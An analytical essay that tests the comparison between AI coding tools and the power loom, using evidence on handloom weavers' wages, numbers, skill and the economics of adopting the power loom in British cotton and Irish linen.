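# Hand weavers, the power loom and AI-assisted programming: what the textile evidence shows about wages, jobs and the value of skill

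## The claim about skilled work and the terms it needs

At the start of the nineteenth century, handloom weavers, who usually worked at home, made nearly all of Britain's cotton cloth. Over the next few decades the work moved into factories with power looms, which ran on water or steam, and the weavers' earnings collapsed. The episode has become the stock example of what a machine can do to a skilled trade. Now that AI systems write computer code, many people argue that AI will do to programmers what the power loom did to the hand weavers.

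*The Loom, the Layoff, and the Life Raft* (2026), from the newsletter The Sunday Signal, makes the claim most bluntly. It moves from the handloom weavers of Yorkshire to the junior developers of 2026 and concludes that the "economic logic is identical". Programmers themselves are more divided. In *Software engineers don't get to be Luddites about AI*, the software engineer Goedecke (2026) accepts that AI is automating the trade but thinks programmers resemble the mechanics who built the power looms more than the weavers, because nearly all commercial software takes over work that somebody used to do for pay. *The loom-maker's luddism*, a post on the blog Neon Vagabond by someone who trained in software, could not find a job in it and now packs meat at a grocery store, makes much the same argument. Goedecke also points out that employers put boys and labourers on machines that trained men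 used to work. When the mechanics protested in a dispute of 1852, the *Times* was already using the comparison with weavers as a put-down, dismissing their protest as "merely the cry of the handloom weavers".

In *Looms & Agents*, the programmer who blogs as joaoabbottgribben argues against the comparison, after finding that nearly everyone who had used it before took it as accurate. The first objection is that textile machines let people with little training make what had needed years of practice, whereas AI-written code still needs someone with the judgement to tell a sound change from a harmful one. The second is that cloth needs little upkeep once sold, while software needs repair and extension for as long as anyone uses it. The second objection weakens if coding agents (AI systems that carry out a whole programming task with little direction) do the upkeep too. The blogger acknowledges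 this and makes a smaller claim, that systems always break eventually, so someone who understands them must be there to mend them. The blogger does not know how many such people will be needed. This is a reason to think that some skilled programmers will remain, but it does not show what they will earn.

The economists Acemoglu and Johnson make a more guarded claim in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). They use the weavers as a counterexample to the belief that higher productivity always leads to higher wages, but do not predict that programmers or anyone else must share the weavers' fate.

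The fear is much older than the power loom. Liu et al. (2025) trace it back to Aristotle, who around 350 BCE imagined a shuttle that wove by itself, leaving masters with no need of slaves. They also list the Luddites, the English textile workers who rose against machinery from 1811. The Luddites appear in almost every article about AI and jobs, which causes some confusion because only some of them, mainly in Lancashire, were fighting the power loom. Those in Nottinghamshire and the Midlands attacked stocking and lace frames, and those in Yorkshire attacked machines for shearing cloth. The Jacquard loom, which came from France around 1805, used a chain of punched cards to control which threads rose at each pass, so that one operator could weave an intricate pattern. Marginal Revolution's *The Luddites Were the First to Attack AI* (2026) focuses on the Jacquard loom, partly because Charles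 Babbage borrowed its cards for his design of a computer. But the collapse in cotton weavers' pay is tied to the power loom, which automated the weaver's movements, rather than to the Jacquard mechanism, which automated the choice of threads.

### The five steps

All of these versions lean on a story with several parts, and some parts could hold for programmers while others fail. Call the whole story the power-loom pattern. It has five steps:

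1. The craft booms. Demand for craft workers grows, and with it their numbers and their pay.
2. A machine tended by cheaper workers undercuts the craft. The same product, or one close enough, now costs less to make.
3. Pay falls before the number of craft workers does.
4. Craft workers are slow to leave, even when other people earn more.
5. The new jobs need other skills, and they pay better only decades later, too late for most of those who lost the old ones.

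The sections that follow test these one by one, on cotton and then on other crafts and on software.

Hand weavers' pay fell as far as it did because they were slow to leave the trade. If they had left quickly for other work, merchants would have had to compete for those who stayed, and pay would have held up better.

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) describe accounting clerks, whose work of recording transactions and reconciling statements looked easy to computerise forty years ago. Since then the number of clerks has fallen by 32%, but their wages have risen by 39%, and the occupation has become more selective and more specialised. That is close to the reverse of step 3. So anyone who predicts the weavers' fate for programmers has to show that AI can do much of a programmer's work and also explain why programmers would fare like the weavers and not like the clerks.

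### Cloth, piece rates and old money

Cotton becomes cloth in two main stages. Spinners draw out the raw fibre and twist it into yarn, and weavers cross two sets of yarn at right angles to make fabric. Before machinery, spinning took far more labour than weaving. The historian Eve Fisher, whom Neon Vagabond quotes, put the work in one medieval shirt at about 500 hours of spinning, 72 of weaving and 7 of sewing. The spinning figure is very rough (a slower spinner would have needed over 2,000 hours), and the proportions for eighteenth-century cotton will have been different, but the size of the gap explains why spinning machines mattered so much. They spread from the 1770s, and the power loom followed roughly a generation later.

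A hand weaver worked at a loom strung with lengthwise threads, called the warp. The weaver pressed a treadle to lift some of them, sent a shuttle carrying the crosswise thread, called the weft, through the gap, and swung a bar to pack the new thread against the finished cloth. The weaver then repeated these steps with a different set of warp threads raised, supplying the power with arms and legs and keeping the timing. In a power loom, a water wheel or steam engine drove these movements. A worker called a tender supplied the loom with yarn, tied broken threads and stopped the loom when something went wrong. Unlike a hand weaver, a tender could run more than one loom at a time.

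Most hand weavers worked in what historians call the putting-out system. A merchant supplied the yarn, the weaver wove it at home, often with the family's help, and the merchant paid for the finished cloth and sold it. The weaver had to pay for the loom's upkeep out of these earnings.

Weavers were paid a piece rate, a sum for each unit of output rather than for each hour. A week's earnings were therefore the rate multiplied by the number of pieces, and a weaver could respond to a lower rate by working longer. Suppose a merchant pays 5 shillings a piece and a weaver finishes four pieces in a week, earning 20 shillings. If the rate drops to 3 shillings and the weaver works long enough to finish six pieces, the week's earnings are 18 shillings. The rate has fallen by two fifths and the working week has grown by half, but a series of weekly earnings would show only a fall of a tenth. Piece rates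 may also be part of the reason pay fell before the number of weavers did, since a merchant could offer less per piece without dismissing anybody. An employer of salaried programmers cannot cut pay as easily and may find it simpler to hire fewer people.

British accounts of the time are in pounds (£), shillings (s) and pence (d), with 12d to the shilling and 20s to the pound. In Acemoglu and Johnson's figures, the average handloom weaver earned 240d (20s, or £1) a week in 1806 and 99d (8s 3d) in 1820. Programmers have shared similar figures for some years. Willison (2023), a programmer with a widely read blog, posted a passage about silk in which a hand weaver earns 30s a week around 1800 and about 5s by the 1830s, while the operator of a Jacquard loom earns 15s and produces twelve times as much. The operator's wage is the more worrying figure for anybody who plans to stay safe by learning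 the new tool, since the operator had learned it and still earned half of what a hand weaver once did.

These are all nominal wages, the sums workers were paid. A real wage adjusts for the prices of what workers buy. If a wage stays at 10s while food and rent go up by a tenth, the real wage falls.

### Three effects of a machine on the demand for labour

A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine usually takes over some of them. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out the framework that most economists in this debate now use, which separates three effects.

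The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when a machine takes over a task. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) gives the example of telephone switchboard operators, who were no longer needed to connect calls once equipment could do it.

The productivity effect works in the other direction. Automation makes the output cheaper, so customers buy more of it or have money left for other things, and demand rises for the labour that the machine did not replace. A bakery that buys a mixing machine can sell cheaper bread, and if enough more people buy it, the bakery needs more staff at the counter. Something similar can happen inside a single job. Conversable Economist gives the example of looking up an article, which used to mean a walk to the library stacks. Its writer can now do this from a desk and so checks many more articles.

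New tasks are kinds of work that did not exist before a technology and that people do better than machines. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers* gives the example of cars, which left fewer carriage makers and stable owners but opened up jobs in motels, the oil industry and drive-in cinemas. The people who lost their jobs may not get the new ones.

Demand for labour grows if the productivity effect and the new tasks together outweigh the displacement. In this framework automation always lowers the labour share, the part of an industry's income that goes to workers, and new tasks always raise it. Workers can still earn more when their share falls. For example, if they get 60 of an industry's income of 100 before a machine arrives and 70 of 140 afterwards, their share drops from 60% to 50%. Optimists and pessimists about AI can therefore both accept the framework and disagree about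 the sizes of these effects, which have changed over time. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment over the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth.

### The craft, the industry and everyone else

People who disagree about the weavers are often answering different questions. Marginal Revolution attributes the Luddites' defeat above all to the new looms bringing patterned clothes to the masses. Neon Vagabond values the 579 hours of labour in Fisher's shirt at about $4,200 at the American minimum wage, compared with a few dollars of labour for a factory-made T-shirt. Both are good points about people who buy clothes, but they don't address what happened to the people who had been making them.

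What happens to a craft, to the industry around it and to workers in general are separate questions, and the answers differed in British cotton between 1806 and 1820. Hand weavers' earnings collapsed, while the industry kept growing, from 90,000 factory workers and 184,000 handloom weavers to 126,000 and 240,000. Real wages across the whole economy stayed roughly flat, as far as Acemoglu and Johnson can tell from imperfect data. The outcome was different in spinning a generation earlier, when many of the home spinners who lost their trade to machines found better work at the loom.

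The same division applies to software. The craft is writing code, the industry also employs designers, testers and sales staff, and almost every other trade uses the software they make. Programmers' pay could fall during a software boom, or hold up while other office workers lose their jobs to cheaper software.

### Two meanings of "skilled"

A worker may be called skilled because the work is hard to learn, or because it is scarce enough to be well paid. The two often go together, which is why people use one word for both. But many difficult things earn nothing, and easy work can pay very well for a while when few people are available to do it.

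*Looms & Agents* argues that judging code takes experience and that AI has not made it any easier. Even if that is right, the pay for such judgement also depends on how many people have it and how many of them employers want. Neon Vagabond reports that programmers fear changes in both: AI could let many more people write workable code, and it could let each programmer do so much that firms need fewer. Neon Vagabond doubts the first because experienced engineers get the most out of coding agents, but this is again a point about difficulty and gives little indication of how many engineers a firm will hire. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker AI*, use the economic sense of value when they define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skill and expertise more valuable.

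Acemoglu and Johnson call hand weavers "skilled and well-compensated" in their introduction, but a few pages later they describe hand weaving as an "easily learned" trade that anyone could take up at home with little money. Both descriptions can be true if "skilled" in the introduction means well paid. In that case, the weavers' good years came mostly from a shortage of weavers, because spinning machines were producing more yarn than the existing weavers could use. That shortage would end once enough newcomers set up looms, even if no one invented a better loom.

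## The boom in hand weaving and how much skill it took

Cotton weaving was a young trade when it boomed. Britain had no separate group of cotton weavers before the 1770s, as the historian Duncan Bythell explains in *The labour force*, a chapter of a 1969 book on the handloom weavers. Spinners found it very hard to make cotton yarn strong enough for a warp, so Lancashire weavers combined a cotton weft with a linen warp to make a cloth called fustian. All-cotton cloth came from the East Indies, and the law forbade people in England to wear it.

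Richard Arkwright removed both obstacles. His water frame, a spinning machine for factories, made cotton yarn strong enough for warps, and in 1774 he secured an Act of Parliament that made all-cotton cloth legal. Around 1780, Samuel Crompton's spinning mule produced finer yarn than anyone in Britain had made before, and weavers turned this yarn into muslin and other light fabrics.

### How cheap yarn made weavers scarce

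Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, according to figures that Acemoglu and Johnson cite. It took 2,000 hours with the first mules and about 300 by 1795, when mules had power assistance. Weaving changed far less. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that a weaver used about 300 pounds of yarn a year, so weaving 100 pounds took four months, while a spinner could now make that much in under seven weeks. In 1770 a weaver had needed six to eight people to prepare and spin the yarn, as Radcliffe, a weaver's son who became an employer, recalled in his 1828 memoir *On Power Looms*. The shortage had since moved from spinning to weaving.

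Cheaper yarn made cloth cheaper, and people bought much more of it. Each extra piece still needed a weaver at a loom, so merchants had to offer more pay to get weavers. This is the productivity effect, except that it expanded work in the next stage of production rather than the remaining tasks in a spinner's job. Britain imported 6.9 million pounds of raw cotton in 1780 and about 26 million a year in the early 1790s. Cotton's share of national income rose from about 1% in the early 1780s to 7% to 8% by 1811–1813.

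Radcliffe watched this happen in one township. He remembered no increase in looms there between 1770 and 1788, and perhaps a decrease. Then demand rose sharply, and in the fifteen years to 1803, which he called the golden age of the trade, people turned lumber rooms, barns and cart-houses into loom-shops, then built new cottages with loom-shops attached. Families brought home between 40s and 120s a week. These often-quoted sums are the earnings of whole households. In 1770, by Radcliffe's own figures, a father and two sons at their looms would have earned between 20s and 26s 6d together, so the gain was large, but smaller than a comparison with one man's wage suggests. Radcliffe was also an employer looking back on his best years, and he fondly recalled the clocks and silver sugar-tongs in his weavers' cottages, so his account may be too favourable.

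Some of the new weavers had been spinners, and others left the wool and linen trades, which shrank in Lancashire as cotton grew. Farm labourers also took up weaving, and Cunningham reports in *The Industrial Revolution* that farmers had to pay more to keep the workers they needed.

Estimates of how many weavers there were in all differ, especially for the early years:

| Year | Handloom weavers in cotton | Estimate from |
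|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | Allen |
| 1788 | 108,000 | Acemoglu and Johnson |
| 1792 | 95,000 | Allen |
| 1806 | 184,000 | Allen |
| 1812 | 208,000 | Allen |
| 1820 | 240,000 | Allen |

The figure for 1788 is higher than the one for 1792, although the trade was growing fast at the time, so at least one of them must be wrong. Nobody took a census of weavers. For 1780 and 1792, Allen started from the amount of raw cotton Britain used. He estimated how much yarn it made, subtracted the yarn that was exported or used for lace and stockings, and divided the rest by 300 pounds per weaver. For years before 1785 he assumed 150 pounds, because the warps were still linen and only part of the cloth was cotton. If he had used 300 pounds throughout, his figure for 1780 would be about half as large. From 1806 he used the figures of an earlier statistician, G. H. Wood. Bythell warned that the early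 data are poor, though he thought 200,000 to 250,000 a fair range for the peak. We can safely conclude that the number of weavers at least doubled between the late 1780s and 1820, and it probably grew sixfold or more from 1780.

### How a weaver's pay depended on the price of cloth

A merchant who sold a piece of cloth had to cover the yarn, the running of the business and the weaver out of the price. Allen uses this to calculate what weavers earned:

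weekly income = (price of a piece − cost of its yarn − merchant's costs and income) × pieces woven in a week

Allen's main example is printer's cloth, a plain, medium-grade cotton woven in pieces 29 yards long and 28 inches wide. In 1800–1817 a piece sold for about 300d and contained about 189d of yarn, which left 111d for the weaver and the merchant together. Allen's good weaver, a man in full-time work, spent 47.5 hours a week at the loom over five days (weavers customarily took Monday off). He sent the shuttle across 100 times a minute when the loom was running, but setting up and mending broken threads took about a third of his time, so he averaged 65. At that speed he wove 61 yards a week, or just over two pieces. He could therefore have earned at most about 234d (19s 6d) a week, before subtracting the merchant's costs.

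The merchant's income was a small part of those costs. Allen puts it at £130 a year on 22,500 pieces, or less than 1½d a piece. Merchants couldn't keep much more because it was so easy to become one. A witness quoted in Chapman's *The Lancashire Cotton Industry* (1904) told a parliamentary committee that a man needed only a winding machine, a warping mill and some yarn on credit to start. Radcliffe set up in business at 24 on his savings from weaving. While weavers were scarce, merchants competing for them passed on most of the gain from cheap yarn as higher pay, but competition would pass it to cloth buyers once weavers became plentiful.

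The formula also shows why weavers' pay could change so much. Yarn took up nearly two thirds of the price of a piece. If the price fell by a tenth, from 300d to 270d, and other costs stayed the same, the sum left for the weaver and merchant would fall by more than a quarter, from 111d to 81d.

### How large the premium was

Allen estimates that scarcity raised weavers' earnings by 93% on average between 1793 and 1817. Economists call this extra pay a rent, meaning income above what the same work would earn without the shortage.

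The figure depends on what weavers would have earned without the boom. When the writer Arthur Young visited Manchester in 1768, a weaver earned about 70% of a building labourer's wage, and Allen assumes that this ratio would have stayed the same if the boom had never happened. If a building labourer earned 100d a week, a weaver would have earned 70d without the boom and about 135d, or 93% more, with it.

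So weavers in these years earned about a third more than building labourers on average. That is well below the "double or triple" a labourer's earnings in Allen's conclusion, which may refer to the best years or to farm labourers, who earned less. The 1768 baseline is also uncertain, because the first version of the study, Allen's *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2016), had weavers and building labourers earning about the same that year. If that is right, the premium falls from 93% to about 35%.

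The comparison with building labourers could also understate the premium. If the boom drew workers away from building sites as it did from farms, it raised building labourers' wages too. Without the boom, those wages would have been lower, and so would the 70% of them that Allen assigns to weavers. There seems to be no good way to settle the premium's exact size. But neither version of the baseline puts weavers ahead of ordinary building labourers before the boom, which matters a good deal for the question of skill.

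The premium did not last through the whole boom either. Allen calculates that weavers of coarse cloth earned a lot around 1780, but that by the late 1780s and early 1790s weavers were back at about a labourer's wage. Their pay surged only from the late 1790s. Cotton therefore fits the first step of the power-loom pattern, in which the number of workers in a craft and their pay both grow, though the two did not rise together year by year.

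### Was plain weaving a skilled craft?

Acemoglu and Johnson call the hand weavers skilled in one passage, but in another they say the trade was easily learned and attracted thousands of newcomers, citing Bythell for both points. Later they add that it needed little "skill or established expertise". Popular accounts, by contrast, present the weavers as artisans who had spent years mastering their work.

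The growth in numbers supports this, because a craft with a long apprenticeship could hardly have taken in so many farm labourers and former spinners within a generation. Radcliffe was carding and spinning as a child, and his father put him to the loom as soon as he was old and strong enough. In an 1834 parliamentary debate, one speaker said that weavers were putting their children to the loom at between eight and ten years old. The speaker was describing what poverty forced on families long after the good years, and a child of nine would not have kept up with Allen's good weaver. But their working at the loom still suggests that a beginner could weave cloth a merchant would buy.

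Weaving quickly took practice, and so did the work around the weaving. According to Cottontown's *The Handloom Era Domestic Textile Production*, a local history of the Blackburn area, a weaver spent almost a third of the time dressing the warp (coating the threads with paste to strengthen them) and waiting for it to dry. Weavers also had to mend broken threads. Patterned cloth needed two sets of healds, the loops that raise and lower the warp threads, and this made the loom slower and more complicated to set up.

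How much skill weaving took depended on the cloth, and Chapman separates fine weaving from coarse. Muslin was delicate, and a witness to a parliamentary inquiry in 1834 recalled that around 1793 weaving it had been "the trade of a gentleman". Muslin weavers delivered their work in top boots and ruffled shirts, and some took a coach. A weaver of cambric, another fine cloth, could get 36s a week at about the same time. Coarse weaving, Chapman writes, required "no special skill" and people learned it easily and rapidly. Government commissioners who investigated the trade from 1839 divided the work into four kinds: work that needed neither strength nor skill, work that needed only skill, work that needed only strength, and work that needed both, or unusual skill. People doing the last kind were still earning 20s to 28s a week, when most hand weavers were very poor. Some weavers therefore had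 rare skills that paid well, but they were not typical of the quarter of a million people in the trade.

Allen describes the weaver's premium as a return to "his now scarce skill", which leaves open whether scarcity or skill contributed more. In 1768 a good weaver earned no more than a building labourer. By 1805 a good weaver of plain cloth earned a good deal more, though he knew roughly the same things. The work had not become much harder, so the difference came mostly from the shortage of weavers.

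A fair objection is that if anyone could learn the trade so quickly, newcomers should have brought pay back down within a few years, yet it stayed high for about two decades. Part of the explanation is that demand kept growing, so merchants were still short of weavers after the number had doubled. Another part may be that the estimates describe a good weaver working full time, and newcomers needed longer to reach that speed than to make saleable cloth. Higher pay for that speed is a return to skill, though it is hard to tell how large it was.

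In the coarsest weaving, the good years ended before they had properly begun in other branches. In August 1793 the Oldham diarist Rowbottom, whom Chapman quotes, wrote of the fustian weavers that it was "nearly an impossibility for weavers to earn the common necessaries of life". He blamed the cruelty of their masters. Chapman gives three other reasons: buyers had turned to finer cloth, weavers who failed at delicate work fell back on coarse work, and coarse weaving was quick to learn. The last two meant that too many people could do the job. The power loom can't have been the cause, because factories had hardly begun to use it in 1793, and there were still only 2,400 in the country twenty years later.

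## How the power loom came to undercut hand weavers

In 1784 Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, dined at Matlock with some men from Manchester who were discussing Arkwright's spinning machines. One of them said that once Arkwright's patent ran out, mills would spin so much cotton that nobody would find enough hands to weave it. Cartwright suggested a machine for weaving. The Manchester men thought this impossible, and he answered that an automaton then on show in London could play chess, which was surely harder. (The chess player turned out to be a fraud.)

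Cartwright had never seen anybody weave when he began designing a power loom. *The Steam Loom*, Guest's 1823 account, reprints a letter in which Cartwright explains that plain weaving seemed to need only three movements, one after another, so he hired a carpenter and a smith to build a machine that made them. The loom he patented in 1785 needed two strong men, who could work it only slowly and for a short time. He then went to see how weavers worked, and by 1787 he had a much better design.

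Cartwright still could not make a business of the loom. According to O'Brien's *The Mechanization of English Cotton Textile Production*, mechanics he had hired in Manchester put off starting on it because they thought it would never work. He opened a factory at Doncaster with twenty looms, driven at first by a bull and later by a steam engine. In 1787 the local newspaper reported a prediction that a child of six or seven would weave as much there in a day as the old method produced in a week. The factory went to auction within eight years. A 400-loom mill that other men had built under licence from Cartwright burnt down soon after it opened. By then he had spent about £30,000.

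The main difficulty was dressing the warp. Hand weavers pasted it a short stretch at a time, as it unrolled. On an early power loom somebody had to stop the machine to do the same, so each loom needed a weaver standing by it and saved little labour. Guest adds that the yarn of 1790 was poorer than what spinners made later, which also caused trouble.

Two inventions in Stockport changed this. William Horrocks began working on power looms in 1795, had about 50 running by 1800, and in 1802 patented a loom that used a crank (a bent arm on a turning shaft) to move its parts, instead of the cams (shaped wheels) of earlier designs. Allen considers it the first power loom to move from experiment to commercial use. Thomas Johnson, a weaver who worked for Radcliffe, the later memoirist, invented the dressing machine of 1803–4, which pasted and dried the whole warp before it went on the loom. With the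 warp ready in advance, the loom could run almost without a break, and one weaver with an assistant could mind two looms.

### How a slower loom could pay

The speed of a loom is the number of picks it makes per minute, a pick being one pass of the shuttle. Allen's good hand weaver averaged 65 over the working day, and his 61 yards a week follow from that. Printer's cloth had 84 weft threads to the inch, so:

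picks per week = 65 × 60 minutes × 47.5 hours = 185,250

picks per yard = 84 × 36 inches = 3,024

yards per week = 185,250 ÷ 3,024 = about 61

Allen's text gives the 61 yards as a day's output, but this must be a slip for a week's, because his yearly figure of about 3,060 yards is fifty times as much. As an independent check, Guest wrote that a very good hand weaver, a man of 25 or 30, could make two pieces of shirting a week, each 24 yards long with 105 weft threads to the inch. That comes to about 181,000 picks a week, within about 2% of Allen's figure.

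Power looms took about twenty years to match this speed:

| Loom | Average picks per minute |
|---|---|
| Good hand weaver | 65 |
| Horrocks's loom, 1802 | 35 |
| Improved looms of Horrocks's type, by about 1820 | about 65 |
| Roberts's loom, 1822 | 76 |
| Looms of 1836 | about 100 |
| Kenworthy and Bullough's loom, 1842 | 130 |
| Looms of 1860 | 200 |

Horrocks's loom ran at little more than half the speed of a good hand weaver, but it could make money, partly because it ran for more hours. Hand weavers at home chose their own hours, which Allen estimates at about nine and a half a day, while a factory ran for 12 to 14. In a mill working 12 hours a day, six days a week, each of Horrocks's looms would have woven 50 yards of printer's cloth a week, not far short of the hand weaver's 61.

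The dressing machine then let one weaver mind two looms and turn out 100 yards. Power-loom weavers were usually women and earned less than hand weavers had in the boom. Allen's calculations start from 11s a week for a power-loom weaver in 1818, while a good hand weaver in the best years could have made up to 19s 6d before the merchant's costs. A mill therefore got more cloth from each weaver for less pay, though it had to pay for an assistant, a building, an engine and a good deal of machinery.

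The gap had widened a lot by 1823. Guest reported that a boy or girl of fourteen or fifteen, minding two looms, could weave seven pieces of shirting in the time a very good hand weaver took to weave two. If the factory worked a 72-hour week, each loom averaged about 73 picks a minute, which fits the speed Allen gives for Roberts's loom. Guest also reported that a factory with 200 looms and 125 workers could weave 700 pieces a week. Cottage weavers would have needed 875 looms to match that, because many of them were children, or women who also had to cook and clean. By that estimate each cottage loom produced less than one piece a week, well under half the output of the good weaver Allen describes.

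Merchants paid hand weavers by the piece, so slow weaving did not cost them more. A merchant choosing between hand weavers and a mill would have compared the cost of a piece of cloth. The mill's advantage in cost was much smaller than its advantage in output per worker, which looks enormous in Guest's figures, and at first it barely existed.

Power-woven and hand-woven cloth were similar enough to compete. Guest thought the power-woven cloth was better because the machine packed each thread with the same force, while even a very experienced hand weaver found it hard to strike the same blow after a break of some hours. Guest admired the steam loom, but the claim is plausible because buyers can easily check evenness, and a machine is likely to weave plain cloth more evenly.

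### The price at which the machine broke even

To find when power looms could first cover their costs, Allen estimated what a mill with 100 looms would have spent on each piece of printer's cloth. He counted yarn, coal, flour for the paste, wages, and the cost of the building and machines. In the boom years of 1800–1817, hand-woven cloth of this kind sold for about 300d a piece, so a mill had to produce it for less. Without a dressing machine, a mill running its looms at 35 picks a minute would have spent 320d a piece. With a dressing machine, it could break even at about 33 picks a minute, just below the speed Horrocks had reached.

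Allen then repeated the calculation as if the boom had never happened, with weavers still earning 70% of a building labourer's wage. Hand-woven cloth would have sold for 245d a piece. To match that price, a power loom with a dressing machine would have needed to run at about 70 picks a minute.

A fall of less than a fifth in the price doubled the speed required because the yarn cost about 189d a piece however it was woven. That left 111d for everything else at the boom price, but only 56d after the fall. Most of the mill's other costs, such as wages and the upkeep of machines, were much the same each week whatever the looms produced, so to halve them per piece, the mill had to weave about twice as many pieces a week.

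Power looms did not reach 70 picks until shortly before Roberts's improvements of 1822. Without the dressing machine, they would have needed more than 80. Allen says Roberts's loom achieved this, but his own figure for it is 76. So by his account, the scarcity of weavers brought the power loom into use nearly twenty years early.

Economists call this induced innovation. John Hicks suggested in 1932 that when one input, such as labour, becomes relatively expensive, people try to invent ways of using less of it. In Allen's version, expensive weavers lowered the standard that a loom had to meet. Horrocks could stop paying for experiments and start selling cloth made on a fairly bad loom, which manufacturers then improved while it earned money. If the first useful loom had needed to run at 70 picks, somebody would have had to finance its development without any income from it. Allen doubts that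 anyone would have, and concludes that without the weavers' golden age the power loom might never have been invented.

That last step seems too strong to me. Even the match between 33 and 35 picks is less impressive than it looks. Allen's example is printer's cloth, but he also writes that the first power looms wove coarse calico and that manufacturers extended them to medium cloths like this one over the next two decades, so Horrocks's early loom may not have been able to weave it. Allen also projected the mill's costs backwards from data for 1815 onwards. A somewhat different cloth or interest rate would move the break-even point, perhaps by enough that Horrocks's loom would not have broken even.

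Weavers' pay surged only in the late 1790s, but Horrocks started work on his loom in 1795 and Cartwright more than ten years before that, so high pay can't be what made them begin. It could still explain why Horrocks's loom was worth using once he had it. Fear of a shortage of weavers may have mattered even before there was one, since the men at Matlock were talking about it.

O'Brien rejects labour scarcity as an explanation for the textile inventions as a whole. He finds no statistical evidence that textile workers in the north of England became harder to hire between 1733 and 1822, and points out that a growing population brought many women, children and migrants into industrial work. He also finds that patents did not shift towards weaving after the great spinning inventions, as they should have if inventors were responding to bottlenecks. He thinks the inventors' lives and surroundings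 explain more, including a widespread belief that machines could do any simple manual job.

This explains well why a clergyman would try to build a loom without having watched one work. I don't think it weakens Allen's point about Horrocks as much. Labour in general could be plentiful while weavers were scarce, and the rise in their earnings is direct evidence that they were. Patents also record ideas, including many that never worked, whereas Allen is asking when a loom became good enough to use. So the weaker claim, that high craft pay brought the machine into use sooner, holds up fairly well.

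It is also the claim that matters for programmers. Their pay is high, so a firm may find an AI tool worth buying while it is still worse than a good programmer, and the makers can use the revenue to improve it. A tool that is slower or clumsier than an expert could therefore still undercut one.

### Linen in Ulster

If high wages brought the power loom forward, low wages should have held it back. Allen tests this with the linen industry of Ulster. A cotton power loom could weave linen after small changes, mainly a sturdier frame and an extra roller to reduce the strain on the yarn, since linen stretches less than cotton. But in the 1840s, when power looms had taken over nearly all cotton weaving in Britain, Irish weavers were still making linen by hand.

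Before the Famine, hand weavers in Ireland earned about a shilling a day. Charley, who wrote about the trade in 1862, explained that at this wage people felt a power loom could not work "much, if at all cheaper". Then the Famine killed or drove away a large part of the population. Wages rose in the 1850s, and manufacturers began to install power looms, first for the coarser cloths.

Gill reports in *The Rise of the Irish Linen Industry*, first published in 1925, that many weavers emigrated after the Famine and that a considerable number went into the woollen industry in Bradford, so the shortage was real. Irish exports of linen yarn grew from at most about 4.5 million pounds in the days of hand spinning to 9 million in 1857, and Gill thinks the extra yarn went to power looms in England and Scotland. If he is right, power looms were weaving Irish yarn in Britain, where wages were higher, while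 Irish manufacturers were only beginning to use them.

In Ulster, women who spun flax at home earned even less than weavers, yet machines displaced them quickly. In 1825 James Kay of Preston found that soaking flax in cold water made it slip easily enough for a machine to draw it into fine yarn. John Mulholland set up a steam-powered mill in Belfast in 1829, and by 1838 Ireland had forty spinning mills. Machines probably displaced spinners faster than weavers because they saved more money. Mill spinning was so much cheaper than hand spinning that even very low pay could not protect the spinners, while the power loom saved little or nothing over a weaver paid a shilling a day. Low pay can delay the adoption of a machine, but mainly when the machine is only slightly better than the workers it replaces.

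Higher wages seem to have started the shift to power looms in Irish linen weaving, but they were not the whole explanation there either. English cotton weavers were also very poor by the 1840s, and they still lost almost all of their work to power looms, so something about linen must have helped the Irish. The historian Kevin James, whose work Allen acknowledges, argued that manufacturers needed further technical adjustments before the power loom was profitable for every kind of linen. James (2006) also studied the rural weavers of mid-Antrim, where hand production persisted after the Famine.

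### When power became cheaper, and how fast it spread

Economic historians have also disagreed about when power looms became cheaper than hand looms in cotton weaving. Von Tunzelmann (1978) compared the costs of weaving a type of cambric in the mid-1830s and concluded that hand weaving was still competitive. He argued that the power loom became cheaper only in the 1840s, after high-pressure steam engines had reduced the cost of power. Lyons (1987), in *Powerloom profitability and steam power costs*, disagreed. According to Allen, his strongest objection was that von Tunzelmann had given each power-loom weaver one loom instead of two, which doubled the wage cost of each piece. Von Tunzelmann (1995), in *Time-Saving Technical Change*, accepted that Lyons had better data but was still not convinced about the two looms.

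Allen agrees with Lyons, and adds that at the speeds of the mid-1830s the power loom would have been cheaper even with one loom per weaver. He isn't an independent judge, since most of his cost figures come from Lyons's doctoral thesis. Guest is more helpful because he wrote in 1823, long before the dispute, and took it for granted that a teenager could look after two looms.

Some manufacturers may have adopted power looms even when they were no cheaper than hand weaving. A government report of 1840, quoted in Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*, describes fabrics that cost somewhat more to weave by power than by hand, counting machinery and repairs. The passage does not name the fabrics, so it can't settle the argument about cotton. It also gives reasons an employer might pay extra. A factory could promise a delivery date, while an employer of cottage weavers could not tell within two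 or three weeks when all the cloth would come back. Cottage weavers could also steal yarn, or sell or pawn the work on the loom.

These advantages were presumably worth most when the two costs were close. Allen's figures show how the power loom spread through British cotton weaving:

| Year | Power looms | Share of cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|
| 1812–13 | 2,400 | 1% |
| 1820 | 14,150 | 10% |
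| 1832–33 | about 100,000 | 55% |
| 1835 | 108,894 | 71% |
| 1845 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 400,000 | 100% |

The shares are rough estimates. Up to 1832, Allen multiplied the number of power looms by an estimate of what each produced, and treated the rest of the yarn as hand-woven. After that, he multiplied the number of hand weavers by 300 pounds of yarn each and treated the rest as power-woven. Part of the jump from 55% to 71% in about three years may come from this change of method, because the number of looms rose by only about 9%. The loom counts are uncertain too. The table gives 14,150 looms for 1820, but Guest put the national total at no fewer than 10,000 in 1823, though he also reported a rapid increase around Manchester and Stockport, from about 2,000 looms in 1818 to 5,732 in 1821.

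Hardly anyone used the power loom during the hand weavers' best years. Most of its spread came after 1820, when their earnings had already fallen by more than half, which is not what a simple reading of Allen's argument would suggest. High pay made the early looms viable, but power looms took over the trade only once they were faster, and by then hand weavers' pay was low.

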